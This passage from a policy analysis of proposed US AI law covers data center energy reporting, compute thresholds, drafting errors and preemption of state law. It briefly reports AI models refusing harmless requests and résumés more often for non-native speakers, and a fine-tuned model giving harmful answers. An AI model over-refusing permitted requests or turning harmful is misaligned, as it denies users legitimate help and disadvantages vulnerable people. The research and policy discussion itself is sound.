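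On November 27, EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872. It would go each year to every data center whose computers have a design capacity of at least 1 megawatt, starting in 2027 with data for 2026. EIA expects 1,400 responses, which would take about 8.7 hours each and cost about $1.2 million in total, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The cost per site, about $830, is trivial compared with the roughly $700,000 a year that even a 1-megawatt site running at full load would spend on electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

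According to 商傳媒, the definition of a site also counts a campus whose buildings share power and cooling as a data center. This is a good definition because if a law covered only individual buildings above 20 megawatts, an operator could put up five 18-megawatt buildings and report nothing.

The notice has a serious gap because it doesn't say whether companies must respond, despite the senators' announcement in April. If the 300 largest sites ignored a voluntary survey, the total could miss most of the electricity. Even with compulsory reporting in the EU, only about a third of the data centers that the European Commission expected to report did so in the first round. Congress should make the survey mandatory by statute so that a future administrator can't make it optional.

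The other gap comes from confidentiality. EIA would collect the data under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality and publish only aggregates. This makes sense for national statistics, because companies answer more honestly when regulators can't use the answers against them. But the national figures wouldn't show residents how much electricity a nearby data center uses.

Congress could solve this without weakening the survey by leaving Form EIA-872 confidential and creating a separate, shorter public report for sites of 20 megawatts or more. The public report would give annual electricity use, monthly peak load, on-site water use, generator hours and both emissions counts. EPA would be the natural agency to collect the water and emissions data, since water is well outside EIA's expertise.

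The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has also approved a requirement for utilities to list customers of 50 megawatts or more in a registry, 商傳媒 reports, and the body that sets grid reliability standards has proposed rules for data centers of the same size. Registries like this help engineers keep the power supply reliable. A drafter could let grid regulators share the data with EIA so that operators don't have to report the same figures three times.

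### State reporting laws

California has the strongest company-level law. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state to publish their direct emissions and those from purchased energy, starting in 2026. It covers the large AI companies, but annual company totals don't show emissions at individual data centers. In 2025, the legislature passed AB 93, a water reporting rule for individual sites. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements before understanding their effect on businesses and consumers.

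Texas has concentrated on the grid. SB 6, a 2025 law, requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to disclose whether they have asked for the same power elsewhere in the state, which directly addresses the double-counting problem. In September 2026 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, released the questions for a survey on data centers' effects on communities, part of an audit that Governor Greg Abbott had ordered. ERCOT was also checking whether companies that had asked for power were ready to build (Weber (2026), in *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*).

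Texas, which generally welcomes data centers, collected this information because it needed it to run the grid. Federal drafters looking for Republican votes would do well to start with the Texas questions and add questions about water use.

### Price protection

Most of the energy legislation that advanced in 2026 was about electricity bills. In March, the White House recommended that Congress write the Ratepayer Protection Pledge into law. Seven technology companies had signed the pledge earlier that month, promising to supply or buy the power they need and pay for grid upgrades. The White House expanded the pledge in July as Congress worked on similar protections (Patel (2026), in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*).

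The House bill, H.R. 9340, covered new sites of 100 megawatts or more. It would have required state regulators to consider making these customers pay for power plants as well as power lines, a requirement that would have been easy to meet (Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge*). In September, Senator Martin Heinrich blocked a House-passed bill on these costs because it didn't go far enough (CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*). He and three colleagues introduced BAAJA later that month.

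BAAJA passed the Senate 62 to 33 on November 19 and the House 249 to 176 on December 1. Covered facilities must pay all the transmission costs that regulators assign to them, and utilities must get financial guarantees before building for them, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). A company that cancels its project may therefore still owe money for the power line. FERC has 90 days, until early March 2027, to propose the detailed rules.

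Estimates of the benefit vary. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, calculated that data centers could pay $55 billion in transmission costs, $35 billion more than under current policy. King, Bower and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*, projected that household bills in 2040 would be $50 to $78 a year lower than without the law. Those savings also depend on easier permits for new power lines, so they don't measure the effect of the data center provisions alone. Cha and Kircher (2026), in *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*, told congressional staff to expect little or no benefit.

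All of these estimates came before a possible exemption. On the day Trump signed BAAJA, the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, that would exempt data centers used mainly for internet access or other communications services. The environmental law group Earthjustice warned that this could cover "all cloud services" and providers of AI such as ChatGPT and Claude (Johnson, 2026, *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*). The House was expected to vote around December 8. If EIA used the same definition for Form 861, its statistics could also exclude many of these sites. An energy title should define "data center" itself, with no exception based on what the computers are used for.

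Price protection and reporting can support each other. Senators Warren and Hawley argued that without regular data on companies' energy use, nobody can check whether they are keeping the pledge (Elizabeth Warren's office). But a price law can't replace a reporting law, because a company can pay all it owes for its power lines and still drain an aquifer. Rep. Trahan made a similar point when she voted for H.R. 9340 in committee, saying that the committee's price bills "don't fully address the water these facilities draw" (Lori Trahan's office's *Trahan Backs Bipartisan Bills to Protect Ratepayers from Data Center Price Hikes*).

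### Siting limits and moratoria

Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a bill for a national moratorium on data center construction (E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*). In New Mexico, Socorro County approved a one-year moratorium to give itself time to write safeguards, according to the office of Gabe Vasquez, a local congressman. Heinrich objects that a ban would push data centers to "the places with the lowest standards" (E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*).

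Heinrich's objection is a good one against local bans, since a developer turned away by one county can usually find another. It is weaker against a national ban, though some projects would then go abroad. Congress can require reports without taking a side on whether to build. A county board that has the records of ten similar sites can negotiate over water with more confidence than one that has only the developer's claims. BAAJA would help a little by setting up a program to give local governments technical advice on data centers (Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*).

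### Objections to reporting

Companies can reasonably say that AI isn't separable from other computing. The same building may run a chatbot, a bank's records and a video service, and one server may switch between them within a minute. This is a strong objection to requiring an "AI electricity" figure from every site, but not to requiring the site's total, which is what the grid and the reservoir have to supply. If Congress also wants an AI share, it can ask for the electricity used by servers with AI chips, a split similar to the one Smith and colleagues make between conventional and AI servers. The result would be inexact, since those chips do other work too, but every company's figure would be off in the same way.

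The trade secret objection has some merit for detailed data. A rival that knew a site's hourly load and server types could estimate how much computing capacity the company has and what that capacity costs, and hourly data may reveal when the company is training a model. Annual totals reveal far less, and outsiders can already estimate them without a federal reporting law, as Guidi and colleagues did for 403 sites. Publishing the report six months after the year ends would further reduce what rivals learn.

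Security is a better reason for leaving out certain details than for withholding the whole report. An attacker could use a diagram of a site's power feeds or the location of its backup fuel, but it's hard to see how one could use the fact that the site consumed 48 million gallons of water last year. Withholding the report wouldn't hide the site either, because the buildings are enormous and appear on public maps.

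The government has only some of the data, though some utilities and operators argue that it already has them all. Utilities have long used Form 861 to report sales to broad classes such as commercial and industrial customers, and BAAJA will add data centers as a class. But if a utility serves 12 data centers, regulators can learn little about any one of them from the combined total. Thousands of local suppliers hold the water records, and some have signed confidentiality agreements with the companies. Letting operators reuse figures they already give their utilities would address the reasonable part of the objection.

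### Whether disclosure changes conduct

No good study has yet tested whether reporting changes how companies run data centers. Evidence from other industries suggests a modest effect.

When Massachusetts water suppliers had to mail customers a report of their violations, the larger ones cut total violations by 30% to 44%, according to *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008). *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger, Reichelstein and colleagues, 2021) found that British companies that had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions cut them by about 8% compared with similar European plants. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found almost the same reduction at US plants after EPA began publishing their emissions. Tomar attributes it largely to managers comparing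 their plants with others, which supports publishing figures by site.

The water result is probably the least applicable to data centers, because a supplier's customers drink the water, while the people who use a chatbot rarely live near the machines. The emissions results are more applicable, but data center operators already have a strong reason to save electricity, which is one of their largest running costs. Water is often cheap, so disclosure may do more to reduce water use.

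Even if an 8% cut carried over to electricity, growth would outweigh it. The cut would save 26 TWh under the low projection for 2028, but use would still be 123 TWh higher than in 2023. Reducing AI's energy use will therefore require prices, standards or limits.

The better argument for reporting is that utilities and regulators need the data. A utility that expects 2,000 megawatts of new demand and gets 500 may build an unneeded gas plant and charge customers for it for 30 years. Regulators can't check a company's promise to cover its share of power costs without knowing how much power it uses. Reporting has these benefits even if it embarrasses no one, but only while the data keep coming. In September 2025, EPA proposed ending most of the emissions reporting program that Tomar studied, which is a good reason to write the duty to report, the list of quantities and the publication date into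 the statute itself.

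## Making the three parts work together

Each title needs its own test for who has to comply. Training computation and spending are reasonable signs that a developer may have built a dangerous model, but discrimination depends on the kind of decision the software makes, and the strain on a grid or reservoir depends on how much power a site draws.

A single trigger would not suit all three parts of the law. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would miss nearly every hiring tool. If the whole law applied only to sites of 20 megawatts or more, a bank with a data center that large would need a plan for biological weapons risks, while a developer could avoid the safety title by spreading a training run over three 15-megawatt sites.

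The triggers should also stay separate after the law passes. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold, which is meant to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Electricity use has no part in that decision. If the energy title used the same definition and the threshold rose to 10²⁷, neither title would cover a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, although training it used as much electricity as before. The energy title could instead require a model report whenever a single training run uses more than, say, 10 gigawatt-hours (GWh), which the developer can measure directly.

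### Four parties in one supply chain

A frontier lab trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes its weights. Over the past 36 months it has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI. It rents most of a 60-megawatt building from a landlord. A software firm with 12 employees downloads the model, spends 10²² operations fine-tuning it on hiring records, and sells it as a tool for ranking nurses. A hospital buys the tool.

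The table assumes the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a discrimination title that covers whoever builds or uses a hiring tool, and an energy title that requires public reports from sites of 20 megawatts or more.

| | Safety title | Discrimination title | Energy title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | All duties, including an IVO | Only for its own hiring | Reports electricity by model and tells the landlord what the power is for |
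| Landlord | None | Only for its own hiring | Reports for the site |
| Software firm | Unclear | Developer duties | None |
| Hospital | None | Deployer duties | None |

The software firm is in the worst position, because it's unclear under the bill whether the firm counts as a frontier developer. If it does, it would have to report a theft of its weights within 72 hours, although anyone can download nearly the same weights for free. If the energy title used the same definition, the firm might also have to report the electricity used in the original training, which only the lab and the landlord measured. The firm's own fine-tuning would use about 5.6 megawatt-hours, roughly half of what an American home uses in a year.

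Counting only the computation the firm adds would solve both problems but leave a gap, because a little fine-tuning can change a model a lot. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a selected set of them. A firm that trains a model on hiring records could likewise weaken the model's safeguards without noticing. The lab that developed the model can run a biological weapons evaluation, but a 12-person firm can't, so Congress could require any developer that publishes a frontier model's weights to test the model before and after some ordinary fine-tuning.

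There is another gap if the hospital doesn't buy a hiring tool and a manager instead pastes 80 résumés into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten. The hospital would still be a deployer, but nobody would have tested the chatbot for hiring, and the hospital's lawyers might not know that anyone was using it. A discrimination title could require employers either to forbid this use or to test the chatbot like any other hiring software.

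The landlord has information that the safety regulator needs. If a tenant trained a frontier model without registering, the Commerce Department might not find out, but the landlord would see the power draw. Biden's Executive Order 14110 partly addressed this by requiring companies to report large computing clusters as well as large models. Its interim threshold was a cluster with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Congress could require landlords to give the Under Secretary, in confidence, the names of tenants with clusters of that size.

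The energy title would also count some electricity twice. The landlord would file a site report on the power its building used, and the lab would report the power it used to train its model there. Adding both kinds of report together would overstate the national total, so the total should include only the site reports.

### How much electricity a frontier model takes

Converting computation into electricity takes two steps. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume 40% utilization, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training then takes

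10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, the electricity is

69.4 million hours × 1.4 kW ≈ 97 GWh

Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips and an average load of 40 megawatts.

The speed is roughly that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. The H100 itself is rated at 0.7 kilowatts, and the other 0.7 covers the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. The total leaves out failed runs, experiments and the electricity used to run the finished model.

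Newer chips need much less. Each Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. A rack of 72 chips draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per chip, and adding 20% for cooling and power losses brings that to 2.0 kilowatts.

| | H100, 16-bit | GB200, 16-bit | GB200, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
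| Power per chip, with overhead | 1.4 kW | 2.0 kW | 2.0 kW |
| Chip-hours for 10²⁶ operations | 69 million | 28 million | 14 million |
| Electricity | 97 GWh | 56 GWh | 28 GWh |
| Average load over 100 days | 40 MW | 23 MW | 12 MW |

The last column is optimistic because it also assumes 40% utilization, which is harder to reach at the higher speed. Even so, the run on H100s would put a site well above a 20-megawatt reporting line, while the 8-bit run could take place at a site that never has to file a public energy report. A law that relied on large electrical loads to find frontier training runs would miss more of them with each generation of chips.

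### What a published energy figure gives away

An outsider who knows how much energy a model's training used, and on what type of chip, can estimate the training compute. Meta's published figures for the largest Llama 3.1 model allow a test. Training took 30.84 million hours on H100s rated at 0.7 kilowatts, or 21.6 GWh for the chips alone. Dividing that total by 0.7 kilowatts gives the hours, and assuming 40% utilization gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the estimate is about 16% too high.

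The size of a training run can be estimated almost as well from its emissions. Meta estimated 8,930 tons for the same model, based on the local grid. At the national average of 369 grams per kilowatt-hour, that implies 24 GWh and 5.0 × 10²⁵ operations, an operation count about 31% too high. A company that wants to hide the size of a training run therefore has to hide its emissions too.

A site's annual energy total reveals much less, because outsiders don't know which chips are inside or how much of their time goes to training. A site that used 500 GWh in a year would have performed about 1.5 × 10²⁶ training operations if 30% of that energy went to training on H100s. If 90% went to 8-bit training on GB200s, it would have performed about 1.6 × 10²⁷, roughly ten times as many.

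Monthly energy figures can help a rival estimate the size of a training run. If a site's load jumps from 30 to 130 megawatts in March and drops back 120 days later, a rival can guess that someone used about 288 GWh on one run. On GB200s with 16-bit numbers, that would be enough energy for about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Grid planners need the monthly peaks, but if the public report came out six months after the end of the year, the rival would learn about the run roughly a year after it finished.

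The same arithmetic would help the government enforce the safety title. Suppose a developer claimed that training its new model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold, but the training had used 170 GWh. Even on H100s, that much electricity would normally be enough for about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as a long run that failed, but the Under Secretary would know to ask for one. The Energy Information Administration's planned survey is confidential, so the statute would have to require that the developer's figures be reported separately to the Under Secretary.

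### Delay, totals, ranges and confidential filing

The FRONTIER Act's July text protects sensitive information in three ways. A developer that releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons can delay its public transparency report, as long as the Under Secretary gets the report immediately. Congress receives only anonymized totals of safety incidents. A developer can also redact its transparency report, but must send the Under Secretary the full version. A fourth method, publishing a range, isn't in the bill but suits energy data well.

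Consider a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and 167 GWh on GB200s with 16-bit numbers.

| Method | What the public gets | What a rival can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 167 GWh, a year after release | The size of the run, too late to react |
| Company total | 210 GWh for all of the year's training | At most 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Range | 100 to 300 GWh | Between 1.8 and 5.4 × 10²⁶ operations |
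| Confidential filing | Nothing | Nothing |

Publishing only a company's total does little to protect it when one run makes up most of its training. Combining several companies' totals doesn't always help either, because if an agency published one total for two developers, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's.

Reporting energy use in ranges hides more detail, but it distorts trends. A developer's use could rise from 110 to 290 GWh without changing its range, while a rise from 299 to 301 GWh would move it into the next one. Confidential filing protects the information best but provides the least accountability, because the public has to trust the agency to read what it receives. It also needs its own exemption from the Freedom of Information Act.

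The law should treat each kind of energy figure differently. Developers should file each model's exact electricity use with the Under Secretary within a month of finishing training, and publish it as a range a year after release. They can publish their annual totals for training and for running models with the other yearly reports. Site figures should be exact, because a water manager can't plan around a range whose top is three times its bottom, and because these figures reveal the least about any one model.

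### One report or three

Few companies would have much to put in a single annual report on all three subjects, even if one report sounds simpler. The hospital would leave the safety and energy pages blank, and the landlord would fill in little besides the energy pages. The reports also follow different schedules. A transparency report is due by the day a model is released, a bias assessment is due before anyone uses the tool, and an energy report covers a calendar year.

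Combining the documents would also mix up their secrecy rules. The July bill lets a frontier developer redact trade secrets from the reports it publishes under the transparency section. If its electricity total were in the same document, the developer could try to redact that too.

Three reports can still share one register that gives every company, model and site a number. The software firm's bias assessment would cite the lab's model number, and the lab's energy report would cite the landlord's site number. If someone later discovered that the model marked down nurses with foreign degrees, the Federal Trade Commission could look up every registered hiring tool built on it. Without the numbers, the agency would have to ask vendors one at a time. The FRONTIER Act already requires large frontier developers to register, so Congress would be extending an existing list.

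The register would need a funded office to run it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill sets up the Under Secretary's job in one line of the definitions, without authorizing any funding or special hiring powers. The registration fees could pay only for registration. The sponsors seem to have noticed the problem. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that their revised outline would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. But that office might struggle to write its first safety rules within 180 days, so it shouldn't also have to build a register for thousands of hiring tools in its first year. It could start with frontier models and large sites, and add hiring tools later.

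### Whether a safety audit can test for discrimination

The FRONTIER Act's annual audit covers only catastrophic risks. Congress could extend the audit to discrimination by adding a few words, but auditing for discrimination would be harder, because a model has no selection rate until someone uses it to select people.

Suppose the nurse-ranking tool scores men slightly higher than women, by a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread. One hospital interviews half of its male applicants, and another using the same tool interviews only a tenth.

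| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less selective hospital | 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| More selective hospital | 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |

The tool passes the four-fifths guideline at the first hospital and fails it at the second. An auditor at the lab can't know how selective each hospital will be.

A model's behavior can also change with the instructions and context it is given. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks had leading models screen résumés. Earlier work suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove racial and gender gaps. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top candidates, gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared. The gaps favored Black and female candidates, so an employer who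 had checked only for bias against those groups would have missed them. A laboratory test that finds no bias is therefore weak evidence that a model will be unbiased when a particular employer uses it.

Some discrimination tests need only the model. An auditor could give it 2,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in the name and check whether it scores them differently. If it does, every vendor that builds on the model should know. It makes sense for the lab to run this test once and publish the result, and for vendors to then measure selection rates among real applicants.

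Safety auditors may be poor at employment statistics, but the July bill lets an IVO subcontract part of an assessment to specialists while staying fully responsible for it. The same rule could apply to bias tests. The IVO's protection from lawsuits over catastrophes shouldn't extend to a careless test of résumé scores.

### When a safety change affects groups unequally

A change that makes a model safer can also make it discriminate. Suppose the lab releases a new version that refuses more requests about dangerous pathogens, and the software firm adopts it. A nurse's résumé describes how she handled blood samples while treating Ebola patients in Sierra Leone. The model refuses to process the résumé, so the tool gives her no score, and the hospital's system puts unscored applicants at the bottom of the list.

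Suppose 50 of the hospital's 1,000 applicants trained in West Africa, and the model refuses eight of their résumés and 15 of the other 950.

| | Applicants | Résumés refused | Share processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in West Africa | 50 | 8 | 84% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 15 | 98.4% |

The ratio between the shares is 0.85, so this step would pass the four-fifths guideline even though the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The hospital would also have trouble defending the step as a business necessity, because ignoring a nurse's résumé doesn't help prevent weapons development.

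The hospital can fix this without the lab weakening its safeguard, by sending every refused résumé to a person. A discrimination title should require that by providing that a refusal never counts as a rejection. The firm also needs a warning that the model has changed. The July bill might not require one, because a developer has to publish a new report on an existing model only after a change significant enough to require another assessment of catastrophic risk. A stricter filter often wouldn't meet that threshold. Congress could require developers to announce any change that noticeably increases refusals.

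The problem is harder when the model refuses the user directly. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) placed short biographies of invented users before ordinary factual questions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Developers have replaced these models several times since, so today's rates may be very different. But a filter that looks for signs of danger in how people write can still wrongly flag unfamiliar English as a threat.

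A discrimination title would usually not cover a safety filter that refuses more harmless requests in one dialect than in another, since refusing to answer a student's biology question isn't a consequential decision. The safety title could require a developer to test for this by sending its model 10,000 harmless requests in standard American English and the same 10,000 in Nigerian English. If the model refused 100 of the first set and 300 of the second, the developer would have to look for a better filter. The new filter should have to block at least as many dangerous requests, so that nobody could use the rule to weaken a safeguard. A safety auditor is well placed to run this kind of discrimination test, because it needs only the model and the filter.

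### How small drafting errors spread

All these connections depend on definitions, and the FRONTIER Act's definitions contain mistakes. The text its sponsors released on July 22 numbers its definitions from (1) to (22) but refers to them by letter. It defines a frontier developer as one whose computing power meets the specifications in "subsection (l)" of a section that has no subsections. The letters match the numbers in order, and l is the twelfth letter, so the drafters probably meant paragraph (12), which sets the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A reader could also easily mistake the letter l for the number 1 and turn to paragraph (1), which defines acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

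The official print of the introduced bill, the only version listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), may differ from the sponsors' copy, so anyone borrowing this wording should check the print first. The July 22 text has at least four references that seem to point to the wrong place.

| Provision | What it refers to | What it probably means | Effect of a literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a frontier developer | Subsection (l) of section 2 | Paragraph (12) | The definition has no computing threshold to refer to |
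| Power to raise thresholds | Subsections (l), (o) and (v) of section 2 | Paragraphs (12), (15) and (22) | The Under Secretary has no number to raise |
| Criteria for raising them | Entities subject to sections 5 and 6 | Sections 4 and 5 | The effect on companies that only file reports may not count |
| Fines for very large developers | Section 5(k), on state attorneys general | Section 5(l), on keeping records | A developer faces no fine for destroying assessment records |

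*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* found another drafting error. The list of conditions for licensing an IVO ends with "and" after the second condition, so either the word is a leftover or a third condition is missing.

A court would probably repair the first error, since the bill makes little sense otherwise. In 1993 the Supreme Court disregarded misplaced quotation marks in a 1916 banking statute for much the same reason. The missing fine is more serious, because judges are reluctant to add a penalty that Congress didn't write. The Attorney General could still ask for an order to keep the records, but that wouldn't restore any the company had already shredded.

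Such errors would be more likely and more damaging in a law with three titles. The Great American AI Act draft took provisions from several earlier bills, on subjects from whistleblowers to data center energy efficiency, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Each bill that drafters combine can bring its own numbering and definitions.

Even if Congress replaced the letters with numbers, the reference might not stay correct. Suppose Congress changed it to paragraph (12), then added "consequential decision," "data center operator" and "deployer" to the alphabetical list of definitions. "Frontier model" would move to paragraph (15), and paragraph (12) would define "foundation model," which has no computing threshold. An energy title that required reports on "any model described in section 2(12)" would then cover a small model that a graduate student trained over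 a weekend.

The simplest protection against broken cross-references is to refer to defined terms by name, as in "a frontier model, as defined in section 2," which stays correct when the list of definitions changes. Committee staff should also check every remaining cross-reference after each markup, because an amendment to one title can break a reference in another.

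## Deciding what happens to state law

A loose definition is even more harmful in a preemption clause, because it can override state laws that Congress did not mean to override. The small firm that sells the nurse-ranking tool may have no duties under the safety title, but it would count as a developer under the preemption clauses of both the June draft and the July FRONTIER Act. Each clause has its own, much broader definition of "developer". Whether state rules for that firm survive could therefore depend on wording that Congress wrote with OpenAI and Google in mind.

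### Express, field and conflict preemption

In express preemption, Congress writes into the statute which state laws it overrides, and courts decide what the words cover. In field preemption, the statute has no such clause, but federal rules are so thorough that courts conclude Congress left the states no room to regulate. Nuclear safety is the standard example. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants, though it let California refuse new plants for economic reasons.

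Under conflict preemption, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Suppose a federal order told a developer to keep a security flaw secret until it had a fix, while a state law required the company to publish the flaw within 24 hours. The company couldn't obey both, so the state law would be preempted. Under a second, much vaguer test, courts also set aside state laws that a company could obey without breaking federal law but that would frustrate what Congress was trying to achieve.

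Even if Congress includes an express clause on state law, courts can still find that state law conflicts with the federal statute. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued over a car with no airbag. The federal safety statute preserved lawsuits under state common law, but the Supreme Court blocked this one because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. If Congress allows a release whenever a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, an AI developer could similarly argue that a state negligence suit over a missing safeguard would undermine Congress's choice.

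### What each clause would do

The June draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Development covers everything a developer does before release, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough. The clause would not affect general laws, common law remedies or rules on how companies offer or use AI after release.

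The June draft's ban would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, but the federal duties would continue. The draft would therefore begin as a ceiling on state regulation and, if the ban expired, become close to a floor. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, explains that the deadline is meant to force Congress to stay engaged.

The same document says the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and preempt California's AB 2013 and part of SB 942. AB 2013 makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942 requires watermarks on AI-generated media. But the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting, as Roll Call noted. Either way, a state could no longer enforce its own statute, although its attorney general could enforce the federal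 one.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, or incident reporting. It preserves general laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and rules on a state's own use of AI. But it has no end date, whereas the broader ban would be temporary.

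Congress should delete the word "new" from the preemption clause because its ambiguity is likely to lead to a lawsuit. "New" could mean obligations that states adopt after the bill passes, in which case California's SB 53 would survive, or obligations beyond the federal ones, in which case a state could enforce a copy of the federal rules but nothing stricter. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the clause as aimed at the three existing frontier laws, which rules out the first meaning, but a court might give more weight to the text than to a sponsor's summary.

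Section 9 also covers more than its headings suggest. The transparency and audit areas are limited to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk from frontier models. The incident area covers reports to the government of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," without that limit. A robotaxi company trains AI models, so it could argue that states can no longer require it to report crashes. Adding "frontier" before "AI model" would prevent this.

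But the clause doesn't mention direct limits on dangerous models. If New York restored the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the ban wouldn't be a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reporting. The state could therefore be unable to require a safety report but still able to forbid the release. Developers would argue that the ban conflicts with the federal scheme, and it's hard to predict who would win.

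Trahan's November summary replaces all this with "floor preemption." The bill would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The full text isn't out, and much depends on who decides which laws are more protective.

Suppose Illinois required incident reports within 24 hours, but only when someone had been hurt. The deadline would be shorter than the federal 72 hours, but the rule would miss most incidents. Federal medical privacy rules list what makes a state provision "more stringent" and require comparing one provision at a time. The 1999 financial privacy law lets a federal agency decide whether state law is stronger. Doing the same for AI would let an administration hostile to state laws declare all of them weaker,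 so Congress should write the criteria into the statute and leave disputes to the courts.

Congress also has little reason to override a weaker state law. A developer that reports to the federal government within 72 hours could send California a copy by the state's 15-day deadline. Congress could provide that a federal report satisfies any state rule that requires nothing more.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the White House's March recommendations call for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The White House has not offered a clause to analyze, so the last column below assumes one that overrides every state law written specifically for AI, apart from the exceptions in the December 2025 order for child safety, data center infrastructure and a state's own use of AI.

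| State law | June draft | July bill | November floor | White House approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Mostly blocked for three years | Frameworks and reports blocked; whistleblower rules probably survive | Stricter provisions survive | Blocked |
| New York RAISE Act | Mostly blocked for three years | Frameworks and reports blocked; ownership filings may survive | Stricter provisions survive | Blocked |
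| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly blocked for three years | Frameworks, reports and audits blocked; whistleblower rules probably survive | Stricter provisions survive | Blocked |
| California AB 2013 (training data) | Blocked for three years | Survives | Survives | Blocked |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (automated decisions) | Disputed | Survives | Survives | Blocked |
| A state data center reporting law | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

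The entries for the July bill assume that the word "new" doesn't protect existing state laws. The data center law is safe as long as it requires figures by site. But if a state made developers report the electricity used to train each model, the June draft could block that rule as a regulation of development.

### A discrimination law that binds developers

Colorado's law shows why a ban on regulating "development" is hard to apply. The law is meant to protect people when companies use software to make decisions about them, and the June draft is meant to leave that kind of protection to the states. Trahan's office lists civil rights laws among those the draft preserves. But Bullock (2026), in the Institute for Law & AI analysis *Congress Should Do Something*, counts Colorado's law among those the draft would almost certainly block.

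Both views could be partly right. A general civil rights act isn't preempted, because it applies to every employer, however it makes decisions. A law written for automated decisions isn't general, so it survives only if it regulates what happens after a system is released. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws regulate both before and after release, because they require developers to prepare documents or risk assessments for systems that employers will use later.

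Bullock expects courts to look at a law's effect instead of its label, relying on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from animals that couldn't walk. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban as it applied to federally inspected slaughterhouses, because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses." By the same reasoning, a state that banned the use of hiring software with untested training data would in effect be telling developers how to train it.

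The June draft gives states a better defense than the meat law did, because it expressly protects rules on "offering" and "use." A court would therefore have to decide how much of each rule concerns the finished product. A court might treat four possible state rules on the nurse-ranking tool as follows.

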